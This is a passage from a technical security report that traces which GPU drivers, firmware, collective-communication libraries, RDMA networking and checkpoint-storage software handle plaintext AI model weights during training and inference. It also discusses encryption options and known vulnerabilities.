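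Gu and colleagues found indirect signs of encryption. The user-mode driver fetched session keys from the kernel-mode driver and called OpenSSL, an open-source cryptographic library. Probably, the user-mode driver encrypts the weights and puts the ciphertext in a buffer outside the virtual machine's protected memory, and a copy engine then fetches it and decrypts it inside the GPU. Gu and colleagues call this "reasoned speculation". If it is right, OpenSSL is also a direct handler, because the plaintext weights pass through it.

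Other questions about the hardware remained open. In confidential mode the GPU hides most of its control registers from the host. The researchers read 4.2 million register positions and found that about 333,000 returned values in ordinary mode, but only 1,042 in confidential mode. The purpose of most of those 1,042 is not publicly documented, so the researchers could not rule out that some reveal something useful to an attacker. They also found conflicting accounts of which processor sets up confidential mode and signs the attestation report. An NVIDIA talk assigned these jobs to the FSP, while the patents assigned them to SEC2. The difference hardly matters if the owner trusts both processors, but an auditor would need to know which processor's firmware to examine.

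Attestation does not fill these gaps. The GPU's report contains 64 measurements, which the owner's software compares with reference values from an NVIDIA service. The owner still has to rely on NVIDIA's account of what the approved firmware does. The tests also covered only one GPU at a time, but the 200 GB model needs at least three.

### Recent vulnerabilities

NVIDIA's January 2026 security bulletin covered five flaws in the driver and related software, according to Rankiteo's *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Vulnerability Enables Code Execution and Privilege Escalation*. The May bulletin covered 15. On 30 September NVIDIA disclosed 114, of which 98 were in the driver and 16 in its software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines.

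NVIDIA rated 63 of the 98 driver flaws as high severity and 35 as medium, and some were in firmware rather than CPU code, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). The flaws included out-of-bounds reads and writes, use-after-free errors, integer overflows and faulty access control. The only critical flaw, scored 9.9 out of 10, was in the GPU-sharing software for Linux, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026). A node that gives whole GPUs to a single owner doesn't need that software.

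People probably searched the code harder, since it is unlikely to have become so much worse between May and September. If so, the earlier bulletins reflected how little anyone had looked. The 2025 record is not very reassuring either. It includes, for example, a flaw that exposed sensitive system information to unprivileged users of the Windows driver (GCVE's *CVE-2025-23288* (2025)), and the flaws in the January 2026 bulletin have 2025 identifiers.

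Twelve of the 15 flaws in the May bulletin affect the Linux driver, according to Tenable's *NVIDIA Linux GPU Display Driver (May 2026)* (2026). The table shows them grouped by hand, based on the descriptions in Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026).

| Class of flaw | Number | Could disclose information |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 4 | 4 |
| Race conditions and locking | 3 | 1 |
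| Access control and permissions | 2 | 1 |
| Input checks in unified memory | 2 | 0 |
| Unsafe default settings | 1 | 0 |

Six of the twelve could therefore threaten the secrecy of data on the machine, while the others mainly let an attacker crash or disrupt it. All four memory errors are among the first six. Rust prevents many errors of this kind, which is an argument for Nova besides its size.

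Raters disagree about how serious these flaws are. Cybersecurity Help rates all 15 as low, while Tenable rates the Linux update as high, with a score of 8.8. Most of the flaws, as described, require an attacker who can already run a program on the machine. This requirement does little to protect valuable weights, because a program with no access to them, such as a monitoring agent, could gain access through a driver flaw.

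### Training and inference

A training cluster and an inference node with the same GPUs can run the same driver package and firmware. In both cases, the user-mode driver turns CUDA calls into copies, GPU program launches and completion signals, and the GPU cannot work without its firmware.

The number of machines doesn't affect the amount of code either. A cluster of 10,000 H100s runs 10,000 copies of GSP-RM, but an auditor with access to the source would have only one program to read. A larger cluster does have more places to attack and more machines to update whenever NVIDIA publishes a security bulletin. An inference node can leave out the display modules, and also nvidia-peermem.ko if its network cards never access GPU memory. Beyond that, an owner can cut little code without removing the driver itself, as a few experimental systems do.

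| Field | Driver on the CPU | Firmware on the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | 550.54.15 and 570.86.15, as tested in the H100 study; vulnerabilities to September 2026 | GSP images from 550.163.01 |
| Published line count | No published count | No published count |
| Closed binaries | CUDA runtime and user-mode driver: no published size | GSP images: 61 MB for several GPU generations (Debian); FSP and SEC2 firmware: no published size |
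| Suppliers | NVIDIA; the OpenSSL project in confidential mode | NVIDIA; Microchip for the boot controller, if present |
| Class | CUDA user-mode driver: direct handler. Kernel-mode driver: privileged code. Unified-memory driver: direct handler if it moves weights, otherwise privileged code | FSP firmware and GSP-FMC: loading and key-release code. GSP-RM: privileged code. SEC2 firmware: privileged code, and probably loading and key-release code |
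| Presence | Both | Both |

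## NCCL and the RDMA network in a training cluster

The GPU driver moves weights within one machine. A training cluster also sends them between machines, because a model takes up much more memory during training than afterwards. Besides the weights, the GPUs store gradients (the corrections computed at each training step) and the optimizer's state. A common training setup needs 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimizer. The 100-billion-parameter example therefore takes up 1.6 TB, but a machine with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory.

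In ordinary data-parallel training, each GPU has a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. The GPUs then average their gradients. This works only if the model fits in each GPU's memory (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*). *Fully sharded data parallelism* (FSDP) avoids this limit by giving each GPU one slice, or shard, of the weights, gradients and optimizer state. A GPU cannot compute a layer from its own shard alone, so it collects the rest of the layer's weights from the other GPUs shortly before using them and discards them afterwards.

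### How much one training step sends

Suppose 64 GPUs in eight machines share the example's 200 GB of weights. Each GPU holds

200 GB ÷ 64 = 3.125 GB.

During the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, each GPU receives the other 63 shards, or 196.9 GB. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, needs the same weights again. If the GPU has discarded them, it receives them a second time, for a total of about 394 GB per step. The 64 GPUs together then receive about 25 TB per step.

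This exchange is an *all-gather*, in which every GPU in the group contributes a piece and receives all the pieces. GPUs exchange gradients through other collective operations. An *all-reduce* adds up the numbers from all the GPUs and gives each GPU the total, while a *reduce-scatter* gives each GPU only the part of the total that belongs to its shard.

Some ways of dividing a model leave the weights in place and send *activations*, the intermediate results that one part of the model passes to the next. Large training runs combine several of these methods.

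| Method | What each GPU holds | What travels at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model | Gradients |
| Fully sharded data parallelism | A shard of everything | Weights and gradients |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each layer | Activations |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Activations |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts (alternative blocks within a layer) | Activations |

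*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes a mixture of this kind, which Meta used for its Llama 4 models. GPUs within a group shard the model and gather weights from each other. The groups exchange only gradients, so one group can fail without stopping the others. This also limits how far the weights travel, but the gradients need some protection too, because someone with an old checkpoint and a record of every gradient since could in principle repeat the optimizer's updates and arrive at the current weights.

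### One all-gather, step by step

The usual software for these exchanges on NVIDIA hardware is NCCL, the NVIDIA Collective Communications Library. NVIDIA publishes the source code but has documented little of the library's internals. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) traced the internals of version 2.19.1 in *Demystifying NCCL*. *NCCLZ* (2026) describes the same main parts, so the earlier account is probably still broadly correct.

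With 64 GPUs arranged in a ring, an all-gather of weights goes roughly like this:

1. Each GPU's process joins the group with a shared identifier and a number from 0 to 63. PyTorch then calls NCCL's all-gather function.
2. NCCL divides the data among several *channels*, which work in parallel. Each channel runs as a block of threads on the GPU and has its own buffer, normally 4 MiB in eight slots of 512 KiB.
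3. A GPU program copies part of the shard from PyTorch's memory into a slot. The whole shard of 3.125 GB fills a slot about 5,960 times.
4. If the next GPU in the ring is in the same machine, the data usually cross NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, without passing through the CPU's memory.
5. If the next GPU is in another machine, a *proxy thread* on the CPU takes over. It waits for a message with the address and access key of the receiver's buffer, then tells the network card to write the slot's contents there.
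6. A GPU program on the receiving side copies the data into the right place in its output and forwards them around the ring.

Each GPU first sends its own shard, then receives and forwards 62 others, and finally receives the last one. In a single ring, eight of the 64 connections cross between machines. Each of these carries every shard except the receiving GPU's own, so an eavesdropper on one of them would collect 98% of the model in one gather. NCCL can spread its channels over several network cards, and the eavesdropper would then have to tap more of them.

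The software that hands out the group's identifier and process numbers controls which processes receive the weights, so it counts as loading and key-release code. This is normally the training framework and the job scheduler. Meta's set-up adds a coordinator that replaces failed machines during training, and an attacker who could mislead it might get a machine admitted.

Which network code NCCL uses depends on the hardware. NCCL has a built-in transport for InfiniBand, a network technology common in AI clusters, and for RoCE, which carries RDMA over Ethernet. It can also load a *network plug-in*, a library from another supplier, such as the one Amazon provides for its own network. The plug-in runs in the training process, so it adds a supplier to the TCB. If RDMA is unavailable, NCCL uses ordinary network sockets, and the operating-system kernel then handles the plaintext weights like any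 other network data.

### Direct access to GPU memory

Without special support, a network card can read only host memory. The GPU program copies each slot to a buffer in host memory, the card sends it, and the receiving machine does the reverse. This leaves plaintext weights in host memory on both machines.

*GPUDirect RDMA* lets the network card read and write GPU memory directly. According to Hu and colleagues, NCCL uses it when the card and the GPU are on the same PCI Express switch. The proxy thread first registers a region of GPU memory with the card, through either a kernel module (nv_peer_mem) or DMA-BUF, a Linux mechanism for sharing buffers between devices. The transfers then bypass the kernel, so a firewall or packet logger on the host would normally miss them.

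GPUDirect keeps most of the weights out of host memory but gives the network card lasting access to part of the GPU's memory. The receiving card checks the access key before it writes, which restricts who can use the buffer but doesn't encrypt the data crossing the network. NCCL's low-latency protocol for small messages always places its buffers in host memory, so some data may still pass through there even with GPUDirect.

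### Meta's library and other relatives of NCCL

Meta found NCCL's intermediate copies too slow for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. Its network for such clusters spans several buildings, and a message between buildings takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack. Meta's library, NCCLX, includes a new transport, CTran, that avoids the intermediate copies. The network card transfers the weights directly from PyTorch's memory on the sending GPU to PyTorch's memory on the receiving GPU. Si and colleagues report that NCCLX shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%.

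This leaves fewer plaintext copies, but it gives the network card access to the memory that stores the model itself, instead of a few megabytes of buffers. In one mode, PyTorch's memory allocator tracks every segment it allocates, and CTran registers a segment with the network the first time a collective operation uses it. The registration can stay in place after the transfer, so a faulty or malicious card could reach more of the model for longer.

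NCCLX also increases the amount of code an auditor would have to read. It keeps the original NCCL alongside CTran and chooses between them for each operation, and Meta also had to change PyTorch's memory management.

Clusters with other accelerators use a different library in place of NCCL. AMD's equivalent, RCCL, extends NCCL's design to AMD GPUs, according to *Tools-CC-Bench* (2026). Meta has written another library for its own MTIA 300 accelerator, which has network hardware in the chip package. Bland, Antunes and colleagues (2026) explain in *HCCL* that special engines on the chip carry out the whole collective operation from a description that the CPU prepares. On such a chip, a single supplier provides both the accelerator and the hardware that does the network card's work.

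### The rest of the network software

Several programs outside NCCL also handle this traffic or control where it goes.

| Software | Function | Class when links are unencrypted |
|---|---|---|
| RDMA libraries in the training process | Pass transfer requests to the network card | Direct handler |
| RDMA kernel drivers, including the link to GPU memory | Set up the card and register memory | Privileged code |
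| Network-card firmware | Reads weights from memory, sends them and writes them at the other end | Direct handler |
| InfiniBand or Ethernet switch software | Forwards packets and sets their routes | Direct handler |
| NVLink switch firmware | Forwards data between GPUs and, on some systems, adds up their numbers | Direct handler |
| NVLink management software (NVIDIA's Fabric Manager) | Configures the switches and determines which GPUs can communicate | Privileged code |

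A single company can supply nearly all of the network equipment. For its current Vera Rubin platform, NVIDIA lists ConnectX-9 network cards, NVLink 6 switches, a choice of InfiniBand or Ethernet equipment, and BlueField-4, a network card whose own processors can run a full operating system. Meta's Ethernet network has three layers of switches within each building. Unencrypted weights can pass through all three layers, so the switches' software is also in the trusted computing base (TCB).

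### Which links are encrypted

Neither InfiniBand nor RoCE encrypts data by itself. NVIDIA's confidential-computing modes cover the links within a machine or rack, and the coverage depends on the GPU generation.

| Link in confidential mode | Hopper, eight GPUs | Blackwell, up to eight GPUs | Vera Rubin NVL72, 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
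| Machine to machine, or rack to rack | Needs separate encryption | Needs separate encryption | Needs separate encryption |

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that on Hopper, all eight GPUs and the four NVLink switches belong to one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance and added the switches to the attestation report instead. The owner therefore has to trust the switches with plaintext.

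Blackwell has encryption hardware in its NVLink connections, so the switches handle only ciphertext and are outside the TCB for keeping weights secret. The GPUs have to do the additions that the switches can no longer do for them. Software support came after the hardware. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user found NVLink missing from an eight-GPU confidential virtual machine, and a later post confirmed that it worked with driver 590.

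Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the encryption to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. The example's 64 GPUs would fit in one rack. An owner could then use Meta's method of grouping GPUs to gather weights only within a rack and send only gradients over the RDMA network. For traffic beyond the rack, NVIDIA says its DOCA software can encrypt up to 800 gigabits per second, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. If the network card does this encryption, the TCB can exclude the switches but must still include the card's firmware.

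Pattern Labs and Anthropic, whose white paper leaves out links between accelerators, give no guidance on these choices, and they exclude training as well.

### What protection costs in training

Lee and colleagues made an early estimate for data-parallel training. NVIDIA had not released the drivers for running several GPUs in confidential mode, so they wrote GPU programs to do the encryption and authentication. With *n* GPUs and *k* all-reduces per training step, they counted

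4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

encryption and authentication operations. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model from 2019, needed 142 all-reduces per step, which gives 1,704 operations on four GPUs. Each step took 41.6 times as long as without protection. The average over six models was 8.68 times.

Sending the gradients in larger batches reduced GPT-2 XL's slowdown to about 3 times. In the experiment closest to the all-gather example, the same model with FSDP on two GPUs took 21% longer.

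Measurements on real hardware have since shown much lower overhead. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared training on eight B200s with and without protection. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, fine-tuned existing models on eight H200s (Hopper GPUs) and eight B300s (Blackwell GPUs). All four researchers work for companies that sell confidential AI services.

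| Training task | Hardware | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit (Asad and Grunseid) | 8 × B200 | Steps 13% longer |
| Same model, 8-bit | 8 × B200 | Steps 24% longer |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 8 × B200 | Steps 11% longer |
| Fine-tuning all weights, 31 billion parameters (Verma and Drean) | 8 × H200 | 18% less throughput |
| Fine-tuning all weights, 70 billion parameters | 8 × B300 | 21% less throughput |
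| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA), same two models | 8 × H200; 8 × B300 | 32%; 30% less throughput |

Lee and colleagues' figures are therefore too high for current hardware. They checked their encryption code against a real H100, but only for traffic between the CPU and one GPU, and the code could not reproduce Blackwell's dedicated NVLink circuits. Their count of operations still helps explain why many small exchanges add more overhead than a few large ones.

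The newer studies disagree about the cause of the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of it to encrypted communication between GPUs. In their tests, NCCL's all-reduce speed fell from 185 to 156 GB per second, or 16%, although their table gives 10%. Verma and Drean found that protection added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink, so NVLink encryption can't be the main cause of this delay. Verma and Drean suspect fixed set-up work in NVIDIA's closed firmware. If they are right, turning off NVLink encryption would save little time on small exchanges.

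All these tests ran on single machines. The slowdown between machines is probably much greater, because confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, according to Asad and Grunseid. Data must go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other machine's CPU, and then to that machine's GPU. Transfers between CPU and GPU run at about 10 GB per second for each GPU. Even if eight GPUs shared the work evenly, bringing 196.9 GB into a machine would take about 2.5 seconds per gather. Eight ordinary 400-gigabit network cards could deliver it in about 0.5 seconds.

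The detour also brings plaintext weights back into the CPU's part of the confidential virtual machine, where its operating system can read them. The TDISP standard would avoid this by letting a confidential virtual machine include devices such as GPUs and network cards directly, but Asad and Grunseid's system did not yet support it. With TDISP, the network card would be inside the protected area, and its firmware would remain in the TCB.

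### Inference sends activations, with some exceptions

An inference node that splits a model by tensor parallelism keeps 25 GB of the example's weights on each of eight GPUs. The GPUs exchange activations with an all-reduce, typically twice per layer. Suppose the model has 80 layers and represents each token as 10,240 two-byte numbers, which is about right for 100 billion parameters. Each all-reduce then combines about 20 KB per token, and the 160 all-reduces together combine about 3.3 MB per token.

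Activations reveal information about users' prompts, and an attacker who recorded enough of them might be able to estimate some of the weights. That would take far more work than copying the weights from an all-gather.

NCCL handles the weights directly in training. In inference where the GPUs exchange activations instead of weights, NCCL is privileged code that can still read the weights because it runs in the model's process. Its CPU code can use the driver to copy any of that process's GPU memory, and its GPU programs can read the memory directly. Monitoring traffic between the GPUs would not reliably expose a malicious version, because the normal activation traffic for about 61,000 tokens is 200 GB, as large as the whole model. The stolen copy would still have to leave the machine, and a node that sends out only text doesn't need an RDMA network.

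Inference servers often use communication code besides NCCL. The SGLang server in Asad and Grunseid's tests used a custom all-reduce. Si and colleagues observe that many applications combine NCCL with NVSHMEM, an NVIDIA library that lets GPU programs start network transfers themselves. The custom all-reduce and NVSHMEM have the same access to the process's GPU memory as NCCL.

In some configurations, weights do travel during inference:

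- *Moving experts.* In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of the experts, and some experts may be much busier than others. The inference server vLLM has an option to rebalance the load by copying expert weights between GPUs while it runs. This makes the communication library a direct handler again. Meta's system for Llama 4, as Si and colleagues describe it, sends the tokens' activations to the experts instead.
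- *Sharing the load at start-up.* Some loaders read each part of the model from storage once and distribute it over NVLink or the network.
- *Updating the model.* In reinforcement learning, the training cluster repeatedly sends new weights to the inference nodes.

A server may also need RDMA even if it sends no weights. Some services process prompts on one group of machines and generate the answers on another, sending each prompt's stored activations (the KV cache) between them, usually by RDMA. An owner who wants to keep the software on an inference node small would have to give up this arrangement or accept the RDMA drivers and card firmware.

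The smallest option is a single GPU, which needs no collective operations. At 2 bytes per parameter, the example model takes up 200 GB and doesn't fit on a B200, which has 183 GB of usable memory. At 1 byte it takes up 100 GB, which leaves room for the KV cache. The owner could then remove NCCL, the RDMA software and the NVLink software from the node, provided the model still performed well enough at the lower precision and one GPU could serve enough users.

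Protecting links slows inference less than training if the software is adapted for confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of about 3% for a mixture-of-experts model on eight B200s and 1.5% on four. Verma and Drean found that vLLM without such adaptations took 49% to 118% longer per token when it served a different model on eight B300s.

| Field | NCCL and related libraries | RDMA and NVLink software |
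|---|---|---|
| Version and date | NCCL 2.19.1, as analysed in 2025; 2.28.9 in Verma and Drean's tests (2026) | Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, to 2026 |
| Published line count | No published count | No published count |
| Closed binaries | None for NCCL, whose source is public; network plug-ins vary | Firmware for network cards and switches: no published size |
| Suppliers | NVIDIA; Meta for NCCLX; AMD for RCCL; the plug-in's supplier, if any | NVIDIA; the Linux RDMA projects; other makers of network cards and switches |
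| Class | Direct handler in sharded training or when serving moves weights; otherwise privileged code | Direct handler for unencrypted weights; drivers and management software: privileged code |
| Presence | Training; inference on more than one GPU | RDMA: training and some multi-machine inference. NVLink: both, if the model is split across GPUs |

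## Checkpoint storage

Each checkpoint a training cluster saves puts another plaintext copy of the weights on machines that do none of the computation, unless the owner encrypts the checkpoint first.

### What a checkpoint contains

Training the example model with Adam, the most common optimizer, takes 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter. A checkpoint normally stores 14 of those bytes. It leaves out the 2 bytes of gradients because the next training step computes new ones.

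| Content | Bytes per parameter | 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 200 GB |
| Master copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 | 400 GB |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 400 GB |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 400 GB |
| Total | 14 | 1.4 TB |

The optimizer needs the master copy because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number.

Published sizes fit this calculation. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives 980 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, or 14 bytes per parameter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 840 GB for the same size, or 12 bytes per parameter, because it leaves out the 16-bit weights, which a program can recreate by rounding the master copy. OpenSFS (2026) describes a benchmark that uses 912 GB, which is about 980 GB if its gigabytes are 2³⁰ bytes.

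An inference node loads only the 200 GB of 16-bit weights, a seventh of the checkpoint. A thief also needs only one copy of the weights, and could take either the 16-bit weights or the master copy. Encrypting the "model" part of a checkpoint would therefore not protect the weights if the "optimizer" part, which holds the master copy, stayed readable. The program that exports the inference file from a checkpoint also handles unencrypted weights directly.

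### One save, step by step

PyTorch includes a tool for this job, Distributed Checkpoint. In the earlier example, 64 GPUs in eight machines share the model, so each GPU has 21.9 GB to save and each machine 175 GB. An asynchronous save, as PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022) documents it, goes roughly like this:

1. Each GPU's process lists the pieces it will write, and one process, the coordinator, combines the lists into a plan.
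2. Each process copies its 21.9 GB from the GPU to host memory. The standard staging code uses page-locked memory that other processes can share. Over a 63 GB per second link, the copy takes at least 0.35 seconds.
3. Training continues while a separate thread or process *serializes* the data, which means turning them into a stream of bytes for a file.
4. The writer passes the bytes to a file-system client. For a network file system, this is usually part of the Linux kernel, which may keep a copy in its page cache. For object storage, it is usually a library in the writer's own process.
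5. The storage servers write the data to their drives. A system that keeps three full replicas stores 4.2 TB for this one checkpoint.
6. The coordinator writes a metadata file that records where each piece is.

PyTorch does not encrypt the data by default, so the weights are plaintext in the GPU, in host memory and, unless the owner adds encryption, on the storage servers. The first convenient place to encrypt is step 3, before the bytes leave the writer.

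Saving checkpoints in the background is worth the extra copy. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that background saving shortened training by 4% for a smaller model and 9% for a larger one, compared with stopping to save every 30 minutes. The copy can run during the forward and backward passes because the weights do not change then. Maurya's *DataStates-LLM* (2026) also uses this property.

Some checkpoint designs put plaintext weights in more places. The AI company Reflection moved checkpoint saving into a separate service on each machine, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The service shares memory buffers with the training program and can finish writing a checkpoint after that program has crashed. Stopping a training job therefore doesn't immediately clear its weights from host memory. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps recent changes to the model in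 the memory of neighbouring machines, which speeds up recovery but means more machines hold data that could leak. Tools that snapshot a whole running process create more copies outside the checkpoint system.

### Storage systems and how often they receive weights

Meta trained Llama 3 using its own distributed file system, Tectonic, which had 240 PB of storage on 7,500 servers. It could sustain 2 TB per second and peak at 7 TB per second, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At the sustained speed, the example's 1.4 TB would take 0.7 seconds. Meta still found checkpoints difficult because thousands of GPUs write at once and briefly saturate the system.

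Much smaller installations can now handle such models. On Aurora, an American supercomputer, 128 servers running the open-source DAOS store wrote a full checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model in less than 10 seconds, according to ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*.

How often a cluster saves checkpoints depends on the kind of training. Reflection's pretraining run saved 7.7 TB every 250 steps. Its largest reinforcement-learning run saved 14.5 TB every 2 steps, so it would lose at most two steps of work if the training program failed. At that rate, a run writes 725 TB in 100 steps, although an operator would normally delete most of the old checkpoints. The storage company VAST Data describes a training run for an 800-billion-parameter model in which a checkpoint arrived every 40 minutes and took a median of 3.6 minutes to copy. The training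 machines had first saved each checkpoint locally, so their local storage is another place to look for plaintext.

Storage software varies by developer. Reflection used a VAST system, ByteDance has used HDFS, and other clusters use Ceph or Lustre. HDFS, Ceph and Lustre are open source, while Tectonic and VAST's software are closed. All of these are distributed systems with code for replication, repair and administration, and any of that code may be able to read an unencrypted checkpoint.

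### Pickle files can run code

Checkpoints also pose a danger when a program loads them. PyTorch's traditional file format uses *pickle*, Python's general method for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these instructions can call functions named in the file. An intruder who can alter a checkpoint on a storage server could therefore run their own code inside the program that loads it, which holds the plaintext weights.

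PyTorch's remedy is a restricted mode, weights_only, which accepts only the instructions and data types that a set of weights should need. It has been the default since version 2.6. The restriction has failed at least twice:

- In April 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) described a flaw in version 2.5.1 and earlier that let a file run code even in restricted mode. It scored 9.3 out of 10.
- In January 2026, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) described another, which PyTorch fixed in version 2.10.0. A file could corrupt memory by applying an instruction meant for dictionaries to some other type of object, or by declaring a different amount of data from what it contained. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) scores it 8.8.

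Distributed Checkpoint writes PyTorch's traditional format by default and uses that format's loading function for everything other than tensors (the arrays that hold the weights). A custom loader example in its documentation turns off the function's restriction. An owner who copies that example has to trust everyone who can write to the storage system.

### Safetensors

Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public collection of models, designed the *safetensors* format to replace pickle. The format avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* defines a file in three parts: 8 bytes that give the header's length, a header in the text format JSON, and the raw numbers. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and the positions of its first and last bytes.

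The loader checks that each tensor's length matches its shape and number format. For example, a 10,240 × 10,240 matrix of 2-byte numbers must take up 209,715,200 bytes, and the loader rejects the file if the positions in the header give any other length. It also rejects files that have gaps between tensors or a header over 100 MB.

The library's code is short. Hugging Face puts it at about 400 lines, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older format for scientific data, but the 400-line figure is out of date. In version 0.7.0, the main source file on Docs.rs, a site for Rust documentation, has 1,521 lines, of which 889 come before the tests. That count includes comments and blank lines but leaves out a smaller module, the Python interface and the JSON parser, which comes from another project. The single reader from the earlier estimates could still finish the main file in a day.

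The security company Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library in March 2023 for EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Stability AI, spending two person-weeks on it. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings: three of medium severity, three low, three informational and one undetermined. The auditors found no *unsafe* code, which switches off Rust's memory checks, in the core library. However, they found that an attacker could append data to a valid file so that two programs would read it as different models. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the developers fixed this, and version 0.7.0 includes a test for it. The auditors also advised replacing JSON, because parsers disagree about unusual input, but the format still uses it.

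The finding of undetermined severity matters most for an owner with old checkpoints. A utility for converting PyTorch files to safetensors had to open the pickle file first, and could run any code in it. Conversion should therefore be done on a machine that has no keys or other weights.

Distributed Checkpoint can also write safetensors files, so a cluster can use the format from the start. The format no longer adds a separate supplier in the usual sense, because Hugging Face contributed it in April 2026 to the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts PyTorch and vLLM, according to Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). But the number of people who can change the code probably stayed about the same.

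### Checking the weights on an inference node

An inference node only reads its weights, so it can check every block against a fixed fingerprint. The Linux kernel component *dm-verity* does this, and Android phones use it to check their system files. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in TEEs, uses it to check model weights.

A preparation program divides the weight files into blocks of 4 KB and computes a 32-byte hash of each. It packs 128 hashes into a new 4 KB block, hashes that block, and repeats the process until only one hash is left, the *root hash*. For the example model,

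200 GB ÷ 4,096 bytes ≈ 48.8 million blocks.

Four levels of hash blocks are enough to reach the root. They take up about 1.6 GB, or 0.8% of the model's size, which matches Tinfoil's measurements.

Attestation normally covers only what a machine loads at startup, and the weights are loaded later. Tinfoil therefore puts the root hash of the weights' hash tree in the kernel's startup parameters, which the attestation report covers. Whenever the inference server reads a block, dm-verity hashes it and checks the result against the tree. The read fails if even one bit is wrong. In Tinfoil's tests, loading from a fast drive took about 80% longer, but this delay occurs only when the node loads the model. A further kernel improvement speeds up such reads by roughly 35%.

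The tree protects the weights' *integrity* (nobody can change them unnoticed) but not their secrecy. The blocks on the drive are still plaintext, so an intruder can copy all 200 GB without altering them. To keep the weights secret from the company that runs the machine, Tinfoil recommends encrypting the disk with dm-crypt, another kernel component, and giving the key only to an attested TEE. The kernel inside the TEE then decrypts the weights, which makes it a direct handler.

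Integrity checks indirectly help secrecy, because they stop an intruder from planting a file that exploits a flaw in the loader. Training checkpoints can't use dm-verity in the same way, because it requires read-only data and a cluster keeps writing new checkpoints.

### How much storage software encryption removes

The amount of software that handles plaintext depends on where encryption starts.

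| Where encryption starts | Software that still handles plaintext during a save |
|---|---|
| In the storage servers or their drives | Everything up to and including the storage servers |
| In the training machine's kernel | Checkpoint code and the kernel |
| In the checkpoint writer | Staging and serialization code, and a cryptographic library |
| On the GPU | The GPU program that encrypts |

Many storage products offer the first option. It protects the data on a stolen drive, but the servers receive plaintext and may also have access to the keys, so it removes almost nothing from the trusted computing base.

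*Client-side encryption*, which starts on the training machine, removes much more. Distributed Checkpoint already has a hook that can transform the byte stream on its way to a file. A comment in PyTorch's source, in a copy on Gemfury, mentions compression and encryption as uses. PyTorch and IBM have tried compression, which made checkpoints about 22% smaller but made saving take 8% to 10% longer with eight threads per GPU, or 57% to 65% longer with one. Encryption would probably slow saving less, because processors have special instructions for it. At 3 GB per second per core, 16 cores could encrypt a machine's 175 GB in the background in under 4 seconds. An owner who wants both has to compress first, because encrypted data don't compress.

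If the checkpoint writer encrypts the weights, only ciphertext reaches the storage servers, their network, replicas and backups. This removes a large distributed system, which may be closed, from the software that handles unencrypted weights. The file-system client no longer handles plaintext either, but it is still privileged code if it is part of the kernel. The staging and serialization code still handles plaintext unless the GPU encrypts the weights before they are copied off it. Lee and colleagues' GPU programs for encrypting gradients suggest that this is feasible, though the GPU would then need the key.

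Encrypting checkpoints requires the owner to maintain a key-management service, and a checkpoint cannot be decrypted if its key is lost. Encryption with an authentication code detects altered files, but a storage server could still return an older, valid checkpoint or delete the latest one. The training program can detect an older checkpoint if it keeps a record of the newest one outside the storage server.

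For finished models, *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds encryption to safetensors. It encrypts each tensor with its own key and encrypts those keys with a master key, which the loader gets from a key-release service. The header stays readable so that existing tools still work, but the tensor names and shapes in it would give a thief much of the model's architecture. The paper describes the trusted computing base (TCB) as a small set of cryptographic functions. That is fair for a file in storage, but once a Python loader decrypts the weights, its whole process belongs in the TCB.

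| Field | Checkpoint and file-format code | Storage systems |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Distributed Checkpoint, documentation of July 2026; safetensors 0.7.0 | Systems described from 2024 to 2026 |
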